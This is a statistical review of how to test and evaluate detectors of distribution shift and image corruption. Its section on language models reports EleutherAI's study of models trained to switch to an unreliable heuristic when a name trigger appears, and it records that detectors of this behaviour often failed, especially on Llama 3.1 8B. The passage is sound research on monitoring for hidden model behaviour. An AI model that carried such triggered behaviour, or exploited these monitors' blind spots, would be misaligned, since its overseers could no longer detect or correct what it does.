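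If each image has one score, and three clean images score 1, 2 and 3 while three corrupted images score 6, 7 and 8, the average distance within each group is 4/3. Of the 20 ways to split the six scores into two labelled groups of three, only this split and the same split with the labels swapped have an average this low, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. When each image has several scores, shuffling whole images keeps those scores together, so the test is valid even if they are correlated.

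Jayawardana and colleagues applied the test to microscope images of bacteria, using groups of 100 images and 3,000 shuffles. Most comparisons between strains showed significant differences, except when both strains belonged to the same species. Each image was a single cell cut from a picture of a whole slide, so some of the differences could come from the slides themselves.

### Why repeated testing raises false alarms

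An ordinary p-value is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance, but a camera keeps producing data. If an engineer reruns a 5% test on all the data so far after each new batch, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25% after 20 equal batches and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% if the testing never stops. If the engineer tests each batch separately instead, the chance is 64% after 20 batches.

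Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated checks of an ordinary lower confidence limit for an average. The limit was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended, when checked once at any sample size, but its error rate soon rose well above 10% when it was checked continuously. They also tried a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among an endless series of checks. Giving each check half as much as the one before keeps the total within bounds, but at an overall level of 5% the tenth check has to reach a p-value of 0.00005. The correction loses power because it doesn't account for the overlap between successive checks.

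An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most α, however often the user looks. A common way to build one is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new score at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. Under the null hypothesis, no strategy can raise the gambler's expected wealth above 1. If the gambler stops on reaching 20 units, and the chance of ever getting there is P, the expected wealth is at least 20P. This cannot exceed 1, so P is at most 1/20. In the same way, raising an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α gives a false alarm probability of at most α, however long the test runs.

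This result is known as Ville's inequality. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses it for the narrower task of confirming that the mix of classes has changed in a specific way the user already suspects.

### Betting on ranks

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, apply the betting idea to a fixed set of n clean calibration scores. These scores divide the number line into n + 1 slots, and each new score falls into one of them. If nothing has changed, the chance that new score number t falls into slot j is

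(1 + number of earlier new scores in slot j) / (n + t)

The five clean images from the ROC example score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, which leaves six slots where a new score can fall. The first new image has a 1/6 chance of scoring above 8. If it does, the second has a 2/7 chance, and if both do, the third has a 3/8 chance. The chance rises because each high score suggests that the calibration set has too few high scores. The probability that all three score above 8 is therefore 1/6 × 2/7 × 3/8, or 1/56. A test that treated the three ranks as independent would give 1/216 and raise too many false alarms.

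The bet depends on each score's position among the calibration scores, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let Z be the position minus its expected value under the formula. Each bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + λZ, where λ is between −1 and 1 and depends on earlier results. Suppose every new image in the example scores above 8. λ is 0 for the first image, so the wealth doesn't change. The wealth is 1.43 after the second image and 1.96 after the third, and it passes 20 at the sixteenth.

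To test the method on real images, Kuang and Xia used CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with the ImageNet-C corruptions. The score was the entropy of a small classifier's output. They calibrated on 20, 30 or 50 clean images and then fed in up to 5,000 corrupted ones. The 15 corruptions, all at the highest severity, and ten random splits made 150 trials for each calibration size. The table shows how many corrupted images each method needed to raise an alarm in 80% of trials, with α = 5%:

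| Method | 20 clean images | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on position | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Bets on position and spread | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Growing reference set | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Fixed reference set with a confidence band | over 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The growing-reference method adds each new image to its reference set, so corrupted images soon look normal after a fault. Like the new method, the last method keeps its reference set fixed, but it allows for sampling error with a confidence band that is very wide when there are few clean images.

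An 80% detection rate over 15 corruptions could mean that the test always detects 12 of them and never detects the other three. The fault was also present from the first image, whereas a real camera may work for months before it fails. In simulations with 1,000 calibration scores and a jump of two standard deviations, the new method needed 11 inputs to detect an immediate change, 27 if the change came at input 200, and 113 if it came at input 4,000. Later changes take longer to detect because the method's bets have become very small by then and adjust slowly.

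One remedy, which Podkopaev and Ramdas describe for sequential tests in general, is to start a new test at every input and raise the alarm when any of the tests does. This gives up the lifetime guarantee and guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α, which is 20 inputs at α = 5%. A user who wants no more than one false alarm per 10,000 inputs on average would have to set α to 0.0001.

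Like the Mann–Whitney test, a test that bets on position misses symmetric changes in spread. In simulations of three such changes, it almost never detected the change within 1,000 inputs, while a version that bets on distance from the middle of the calibration scores nearly always did. Splitting the starting money equally between the two bets covers both shifts in position and changes in spread, and the combined wealth is always at least half of what the better bet would have reached with all the money.

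Kuang and Xia also prove a limit that no amount of new data can overcome. If a fault raises normally distributed scores by d standard deviations, the power of any test that is valid for every score distribution is at most

Φ(d√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α))

where n is the number of clean calibration inputs. An endless stream shows exactly what the new scores look like, but the test still knows the old ones only from n examples. For the score with an AUROC of 0.60 and α = 5%, the limit is 48% with 20 clean images, 81% with 50 and 97% with 100.

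### Shifts that do no harm

A valid alarm may still not be worth acting on. In Rabanser and colleagues' COIL-100 test, the new viewing angles did not reduce accuracy, and in Bar-Shalom and colleagues' experiments, zooming out to 90% reduced ResNet50's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Harm also depends on the model. In the latter experiments, moderately strong noise reduced ResNet50's accuracy by 12 points and a small vision transformer's by 53. A test on the images alone could not detect this difference because both models received the same noise.

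If correct labels are available, even with a delay, the user can test accuracy directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas begin with an upper confidence limit for the model's error rate on clean data. As labelled new inputs arrive, they update a lower limit for the error rate on new data, which is valid at all times. They raise an alarm only when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance the user chose.

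One experiment applied the test to damaged handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the three kinds of damage, only shifting the digit sideways or up and down consistently triggered the alarm, even though it looks the mildest. Motion blur and a zigzag line drawn across the digit are obvious to the eye, but neither was consistently harmful. Another experiment used CIFAR-10 images with three levels of fog. The model gave a set of possible labels for each image, and the test checked how often the set contained the right one. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

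Labels are often too expensive or arrive too late. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) proposes a test called D-SOS (dsos in its software package) that uses anomaly scores instead. Its null hypothesis is that the new data are not substantively worse than the old, so a shift towards lower scores is not evidence against it. The test statistic is an AUROC that gives more weight to high scores.

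Detectors A and B from the section on thresholds show the effect of the weighting. In case A, half of the new inputs score above all the old ones. In case B, the new data merely lack the lowest-scoring half of the old data. The ordinary AUROC is 0.75 in both cases. With a weight of (1 − FPR)² along the ROC curve, for example, the weighted average of the TPR is 0.63 in case A and 0.47 in case B, compared with 0.25 for identical data. Case A therefore counts as more serious, which makes sense if high scores indicate a problem.

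The result of a batch test depends on the score it uses. Kamulete shows this with measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. When the test set consisted of the most typical flowers, a test that scored how unusual each flower was raised no alarm. Tests that scored the classifier's errors or its uncertainty raised one, because many of the most typical flowers lie where the measurements of two species overlap.

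Another comparison used a random split of the flowers. A classifier trained to tell the two parts apart gave a p-value of about 0.004, while the other three scores did not indicate that one part was worse than the other. Kamulete presents this as the kind of false alarm that dsos avoids. The result is weak evidence for that, because a valid test gives a p-value that low for about one random split in 250.

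The test computes its p-value by reshuffling the scores, which assumes that the old and new scores have the same distribution, so with enough data even a very slight worsening will be significant, despite the word "substantively" in the null hypothesis. The package's documentation, *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, warns that the test is invalid if the old scores come from data used to train the model, because those scores tend to be too favourable. Taking the old scores from fresh validation data avoids this problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the test is designed to run once, for example at the end of a year, and not continuously.

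### Odd behaviour in language models

Researchers have used the same kinds of score to detect when a language model has begun to work in an unusual way. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained models to answer questions as accurately as possible when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained the name Bob. The group trained a detector on the models' internal activations for easy Alice questions, then tested how well it could pick out the Bob prompts among hard questions. The average AUROC in the original experiments was 0.95.

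Every normal prompt in the task contained the word "Alice", so a detector could succeed by responding to that word without detecting any change in how the model worked out its answers. The researchers therefore made a harder version with 16 names of each type, and tested the detector only on names that were not in its training data. On this version, with the model Mistral 7B, the best detector that judged each prompt separately used Mahalanobis distance and had an average AUROC of 0.87.

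Giving the detector the whole unlabelled test set raised the best average to 0.94. The method finds the direction in which the test activations vary most, relative to the normal ones, and gives high scores to prompts far out in that direction. Unlike averaging a batch, it still produces a score for each prompt. The gain requires many anomalies of the same type. All the Bob prompts followed one strategy per task, which favours this method, and EleutherAI notes that the advantage might disappear if every anomaly were new.

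An ordinary two-sample test would be of little use here because, on some tasks, the hard questions produced different activations from the easy ones even when the model was answering normally. The test could therefore detect a shift in a batch with no Bob prompts.

The methods did much worse on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report that the best average AUROC on Llama was 0.76 for detectors that judged prompts separately and 0.79 with access to the test set. The averages hide a sharp divide between arithmetic and other tasks. The table gives the mean over all the detectors they tried:

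| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |

On some tasks, Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for the two sets of names, which left nothing to detect. It had learned to do so for city populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did little better than chance on average. The detectors' performance closely tracked the distance between the average activations for the two types of prompt, relative to their overall spread, and that distance was smaller in Llama.

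EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging because a model could evidently develop important unusual behaviour that these methods would miss. It gave the work a lower priority. In their 2025 paper, Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes ones would probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

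## Flaws in the comparison that create or hide separation

A high AUROC or a small p-value is evidence that the scores of two groups differ, whatever the reason. If the corrupted photographs also come from a different camera than the clean ones, the score may reflect the camera difference. Rerunning the whole evaluation with no corruption applied, but with the same labels and every other step unchanged, catches most such errors. The AUROC should then be close to 0.5 if nothing besides the corruption separates the groups.

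### Running the evaluation without the corruption

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) ran this control on eight detectors that monitor a simulated spacecraft while a trained controller lands it. Each run lasts up to 500 steps, and the detectors score every step. In the main experiments, one of nine faults, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine, begins at step 166, and every step from then on is labeled anomalous. The control has no fault, but the steps from 166 on are still labeled anomalous.

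One detector, which measures how quickly the craft's path diverges from similar paths, had an AUROC of 0.812 on these undamaged runs. Five others had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. Their scores tend to rise during a normal run, so late steps look more anomalous than early ones. A score that only counted the steps would have an AUROC of 1. The remaining two detectors had AUROCs below 0.5, so the same flaw could hide a real response to a fault in their scores.

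To remove the effect, Mittag and colleagues compared each step after the start of a fault with the same step of a clean run with the same random seed. The path-divergence detector's AUROC, averaged over the nine faults, fell from 0.901 to 0.539. The best detector predicts the craft's next state from its current state and engine command, and uses the prediction error as its score. Its AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

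They also report a simpler correction, which subtracts the control's AUROC from the original AUROC and adds 0.5. This lowers the scores of good detectors too much. A detector that separated every fault perfectly but had a control AUROC of 0.68 would score only 0.82. Matching the steps avoids this, but a fault can send the craft somewhere the clean run never goes, so the two runs may match in time but not in position.

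A related check is to vary the strength of the fault. If the score responds to the fault, the AUROC should rise with severity and approach 0.5 as severity approaches zero. Mittag and colleagues did this for the prediction-error detector with a fault that multiplies each change in the craft's state by a constant:

| Severity | Multiplier | AUROC | FPR at TPR 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
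| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 17% |

The same detector was the slowest to raise an alarm. On average, it took 272 of the 334 steps after the fault began, counting runs with no alarm as 334. Its threshold was the highest score on a set of clean validation steps, and most faulty steps scored higher than their clean counterparts but still below that threshold. A detector based on statistics of recent steps had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but took only 49 steps.

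A short delay also doesn't show that a detector works. A third detector had a delay of 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.495, so its alarms may have had little to do with the faults. All these results come from one simulated task and one controller, with 20 runs per fault.

For photographs, the control splits the clean images at random into two groups and puts one group through every step of the corruption program with the damage turned off. With 1,000 images per group, the AUROC should fall between about 0.475 and 0.525 in 95% of tests. If the real experiment takes its clean and corrupted images from different collections, the control must take its two groups from those same collections, or it cannot reveal a difference between them.

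### File size, format and other confounds

A confound is a difference between the groups other than the one the researcher wants to detect. The clearest recent examples come from detectors of AI-generated images, where the positive class is "generated". *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) reports that every real image in the Chameleon benchmark is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. A detector that used only image width would have an AUROC of 0.99996.

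File format can also create separation. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a collection where all the real images share one JPEG quantisation table (the numbers that set how coarsely the file stores detail) and all the generated images share another, so the file header alone separates the classes. One detector had an AUROC of 0.9961 on this collection, but it is unknown how much of that came from the compression. EleutherAI's prompts with the name Alice had the same weakness.

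Compression and resizing change the pixels, so they can affect even a detector that never reads the header. *BIAS-ID* (2026) found that two detectors gave lower scores to more heavily compressed images and that three tended to give higher scores to enlarged ones, whether or not the images were real.

Confounds can also make a score falsely appear robust. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested a score on GenImage, where the real images are JPEGs and the generated ones are lossless PNGs. Heavily compressing all the images raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.762, as if compression helped detection. The real images had already been compressed, so the new compression changed them less. When Zhou and Wang first saved every image as a high-quality JPEG, the gain halved, and most of the remaining gain came from one image generator.

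In other cases a confound hides separation. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) tested a detector of edited photographs on a collection that mixes JPEG and TIFF files. The AUROC was 0.971 on the full collection and 0.990 on the JPEGs alone.

Mislabelled images hide separation too. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, report that in some OOD test sets for ImageNet, more than half of the images contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. If a share ε of the positive inputs are really ordinary ones, a detector with a true AUROC of A gets

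(1 − ε)A + ε/2

When ε is one half, a perfect detector gets an AUROC of 0.75. A test set of damaged images has this problem if the damage is too weak to change many of them.

### Matching the two groups

The safest way to test artificial damage is to start with one set of photographs and treat the clean and corrupted versions alike apart from the corruption. They should have the same crop and size, and the same program should save them with the same settings. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) does this by converting all its images to JPEG with identical quantisation tables. ImageNet-C's corrupted images were saved as JPEG one extra time, so the clean photographs need an extra save as well.

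Saving every file again in the same way doesn't erase earlier compression, so it can't make files that started in different formats match fully. If compression is the damage being studied, the detector should find that earlier difference, and only the final save should be the same for all files.

A useful test of whether the groups are well matched is to train a simple classifier on only width, height and file format. If they are, it should do no better than chance. The test should exclude file size, because noise makes a JPEG larger and blur makes it smaller. A classifier based on file size is better treated as a simple baseline that the proposed detector should beat.

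Matching can introduce a new difference. Pandey compared generated images with camera photographs more than 4,000 pixels wide, and matched their sizes in two ways, by shrinking each photograph and by cropping a piece of the right size from its centre. At a threshold set for an FPR of 5%, Pandey's detector found 84.5% of the generated images when the photographs were shrunk, and a rival detector found 80.3%. When the photographs were cropped, the figures were 68.2% and 77.9%, so the matching method determined which detector found more. Shrinking alters the fine detail and cropping shows only a small part of the scene, so results are more convincing if they hold under both.

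Controlling for some confounds requires an extra group of clean images. Pandey trained detectors to recognise photographs that had passed through an autoencoder, which makes them slightly smoother. To stop the detectors from treating all smooth images as generated, Pandey added blurred photographs to the training data and labelled them as real. One version trained without the blurred photographs found 8.6 percentage points more of the generated images in GenImage, but it flagged 39.9% of slightly blurred real photographs, compared with 4.0% when trained with them. In a test with only sharp real photographs, the worse detector would have scored higher. The clean set for a corruption detector should also include unusual but harmless images, such as night scenes and plain backgrounds.

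### Scores that point the wrong way

An anomaly score is used on the assumption that higher means more anomalous. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the score separates the groups, but in the opposite direction. Researchers may then be tempted to reverse the sign and report one minus the AUROC.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, show why this often fails. They took image collections with ten classes, held out each class in turn as the anomaly, and fitted three standard detectors to the other nine. This makes 30 AUROCs per collection. They also measured how mixed the classes are, as the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to other classes. For detectors that worked directly on pixels, the results were:

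| Collection | Neighbours from other classes | AUROC below 0.5 | AUROC within 0.05 of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 24% | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76% | 13 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Imagenette | 78% | 13 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

If ten equally common classes were mixed at random, about 90% of the neighbours would come from other classes, and the last two collections are not far from that. A held-out class then lies among the normal images and may be closer to the centre than many of them. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC of the classes below 0.5 but lower it for those above 0.5. A user does not know which kind of anomaly will arrive, so cannot know which direction to use.

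The direction of a score can also depend on a setting. One of Zhou and Wang's scores adds noise to an image and measures how much a network's features change, on the theory that generated images change more. For images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the AUROC was 0.534 with very weak noise, 0.405 with a middle level of noise and 0.149 with strong noise. At the middle level, the AUROC for another generator, BigGAN, was 0.933. Reversing the score at that level would raise the AUROC for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.595 but lower it for BigGAN to 0.067.

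Looking at the labels before deciding whether high or low scores indicate corruption inflates the AUROC, even for a useless score. A useless score's AUROC is equally likely to fall above or below 0.5, and reversing the direction whenever it falls below moves it above. The average reported AUROC is then about 0.61 with ten inputs per group and 0.55 with 50.

The inflation is greater when the researcher chooses the direction separately for each type of damage. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.80 for blur and 0.30 for noise. Reversing the score for noise raises that AUROC to 0.70, so the average is 0.75. A user who has to choose one direction for an equal mix of both gets 0.55.

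The researcher should therefore fix the direction in advance, or choose it on separate data and not change it afterwards. If damage can either raise or lower the score, the distance from the typical clean score is a better score to use.

### Pooling different groups

Researchers often combine several types of input into one AUROC. Suppose a detector gives these scores to indoor and outdoor photographs:

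| | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 1 | 2 |
| Outdoor | 5 | 6 |

Within each group the AUROC is 1. If the groups are equally common, pairing a random corrupted photograph with a random clean one gives four equally likely combinations of indoor and outdoor. The corrupted photograph scores higher in three of them. In the fourth, a corrupted indoor photograph scores 2 and a clean outdoor one scores 5, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

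Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, give the general formula for a score of this kind. If group g makes up a share q_g of the inputs, and corruption is equally common in every group, then

pooled AUROC = ½ + ½ Σ q_g²

The same detector has a pooled AUROC of 0.53 with 15 equal groups and 0.91 with two groups in a 90:10 ratio. The difference comes entirely from the mix of groups. The pooled figure is correct for a user who applies a single threshold, but a user who can tell indoor from outdoor photographs can set a threshold for each and get perfect results.

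Pooling can also create separation. Suppose night photographs always score 5 and day photographs always score 1, whether or not they are corrupted. If 80% of the corrupted photographs and 20% of the clean ones were taken at night, the pooled AUROC is 0.80, although it is 0.5 among night photographs and 0.5 among day photographs.

When several corruption types share one set of clean images, each corrupted image is compared with the same clean ones, so the pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the separate types, weighted by the number of images of each type. A detector with a higher AUROC than another on every type therefore also has a higher AUROC on every mix. But the average can hide large differences between types. Zhou and Wang's noise-based score had a pooled AUROC of 0.692, the average across seven generators whose separate AUROCs ranged from 0.408 to 0.931. Pooling can also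 hide differences between severities. A test set with equal numbers of images at all five severities represents a camera's faults only if mild and severe ones are equally common.

### An audit on ImageNet-C

The rule about sharing clean images fails when both classes differ from group to group. Movahhedrad and colleagues studied such a case with confidence scores from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. All their images were corrupted. The positive class was the images the classifier got wrong, and the negative class was those it got right, so a badly blurred photo of a dog counted as a negative if the classifier still labelled it correctly. Their AUROCs therefore measure how well a score predicts mistakes, not how well it distinguishes corrupted images from clean ones.

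The study applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to 1,000 photographs at severities 1, 3 and 5, producing 45,000 images. The classifier's error rate ranged from 24.7% for mild brightness changes to 93.0% for the strongest impulse noise. The study compared every pair of four scores at each severity, making 18 comparisons. The scores were the maximum softmax probability, the entropy, the energy and the gap between the two highest logits. One part of the photographs was used to find the winner of each comparison, and another to check whether it would still win if the mix of corruptions changed.

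With the corruptions grouped into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital damage), one score won in every family in 15 of the 18 comparisons. On the second set of photographs, all 15 winners stayed ahead for every mix of families. With the 15 corruption types as separate groups, one score won on every type in 14 comparisons. Ten of these winners stayed ahead for every mix, and three cases were unresolved. In the remaining case, which compared the energy with the logit gap at severity 5, at least one mix reversed the order by 0.05 or more.

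Reversals were more common among 35 methods for predicting a language model's mistakes on four sets of questions. One method did better than the other on all four sets in 239 pairs, but some mix of the sets reversed the order in 66 of those pairs. Replacing each score with its rank within its own set of questions removed all 66 reversals. A separate clean calibration set for night photographs, described in the section on thresholds, works in much the same way.

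### Tuning on the corruptions used for testing

Most detectors have adjustable settings, such as the layer of the network or the temperature in the energy score. Choosing the setting with the highest test AUROC inflates the reported result. For 20 unrelated scores that do not respond to corruption, tested on 50 clean and 50 corrupted inputs, the best AUROC averages about 0.61. Settings of one method usually give similar scores, which reduces the inflation, but a researcher may try far more than 20 settings.

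Pandey gives an unusually open account of such a choice. The first version of the detector read the last layer of a network. A small trial on images from two of the test sets, GenImage and Chameleon, then suggested layers in the middle. Synthbuster, the collection with the shrunken and cropped photographs, had no part in the decision. The table shows the share of generated images found at a threshold set for an FPR of 5%:

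| Test set | Last layer | Middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Chameleon | 61.2% | 33.9% |
| Synthbuster, shrunken photographs | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Synthbuster, cropped photographs | 86.3% | 68.2% |

The middle layers' eight-point gain on GenImage did not carry over to the new collection. A reader who saw only the GenImage result would have thought the middle layers were clearly better.

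If a researcher picks the layer that best detects motion blur, testing it on motion blur in new photographs does not show how well it detects other types of corruption. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues propose a form of cross-validation for detectors that train on some OOD data. It splits the normal data in the usual way but keeps each OOD class whole, so that no OOD class appears in both training and testing. For corruptions, each type would be treated as a class. Defocus blur and motion blur are so similar that it is better to hold out all types of blur together.

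### Different splits and training seeds

The performance of a detector that uses a neural network also depends on the seed, the number that determines the network's random starting weights. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) found in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* that the seed hardly affects a classifier's accuracy but can change which detector looks best.

Szyc and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 ten times with different seeds and tested seven detectors on photographs of house numbers. The standard deviation of the classifier's accuracy was only about 0.3 percentage points. But the AUROC of a detector based on the distance to the nearest training images differed by 50 points between the best and worst seeds. Depending on the seed, it could be the best of the seven detectors or the worst. Detectors that use the classifier's outputs varied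 much less.

Three public versions of nearly the same network had accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%, but the AUROC of a score based on the highest logit ranged from 70% to 89% across them. By comparison, the best detector in a large benchmark that Szyc and colleagues cite usually leads the second by less than three points.

Drawing a different sample of the house-number images, by contrast, changed the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC by less than one point. A bootstrap confidence interval captures only this kind of variation.

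Five splits of the classes into known and unknown may be too few to compare detection methods. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) simulated 1,000 such splits, then repeatedly drew five and compared the methods' average results, as many papers do. Which of the leading methods won depended largely on chance. On one dataset, every method, including the simple softmax baseline, had more than a 15% chance of achieving the best average area under the precision–recall curve.

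Researchers who recommend a method should therefore train several networks, report the spread of results, and treat networks, not images, as the independent observations when comparing methods. An engineer with one finished network needs to test only that network, but has to repeat the test after every retraining.

### What "out-of-distribution" leaves open

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, trace some of these difficulties to how researchers pose the problem. Researchers often estimate the density p(x) of the reference data and flag inputs where it is low. They argue that this finds outliers, whereas OOD detection means deciding whether an input came from the reference distribution or from a specified other distribution. The tasks differ because the other distribution may produce inputs that are not outliers.

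Their example uses a single number x. The reference data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other data have the same mean but a much smaller standard deviation ε. The other data lie close to zero, where the reference density is highest, so they look more normal than the reference data. Flagging low density is the same as using x² as the anomaly score, and its AUROC works out as

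AUROC = (2/π) · arctan(ε)

The AUROC is 0.06 with ε = 0.1 and 0.70 with ε = 2, where the other data are more spread out. Even though the score uses the exact reference density, it performs worse than chance against the first alternative and is useful only against the second.

The best score depends on both distributions, p_in and p_out. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a detector that flags inputs with a high likelihood ratio, p_out(x)/p_in(x), has the highest possible TPR for its FPR. In the example, this ratio rises with x² if ε is above 1 and falls with x² if ε is below 1, so whether the score should rise or fall with x² depends on the alternative. Without an alternative, the ratio can't be calculated and there is no definite best detector.

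Zhang and Wischik then show that many existing scores amount to a likelihood ratio with an assumed distribution for OOD inputs. Using the density alone assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible values. Another method adjusts the density for how well a standard program compresses the image, which in effect assumes that simple images are more likely to be OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a related criticism of scores based on a classifier trained only on in-distribution data.

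An engineer can set the false positive rate using only clean inputs, without specifying a fault that has not happened yet. The true positive rate requires an assumption about the corrupted inputs, but a partial one can be enough. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) confirms that perfect detection is impossible in general if the reference and OOD distributions overlap, but gives methods that can learn to detect OOD inputs in some cases, for example if they always lie at least a certain distance from the reference data.

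Some faults do not meet any such condition. A camera stuck replaying old footage produces ordinary photographs, so a detector that judges each one separately flags them no more often than clean ones. Mittag and colleagues' experiments included a similar fault, in which the sensors reported the craft's state from several steps earlier. The prediction-error detector, which also uses the engine commands, had the highest AUROC on this fault, at 0.697.

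A claim that a detector finds "unseen corruptions" needs to specify which corruptions it covers. Holding out whole types during development gives some evidence, but the sample size is then the number of types, not the number of images. Suppose a detector passes a test on all 15 ImageNet-C types, none of which was used for training or tuning. If future faults were random draws from the same pool as those 15, the detector could still fail on up to 18% of them, at 95% confidence. The 15 types fall into four families, and if only the families count as independent kinds of damage, the limit rises to 53%. Real faults, such as water inside a lens, may not come from that pool, in which case neither limit applies.
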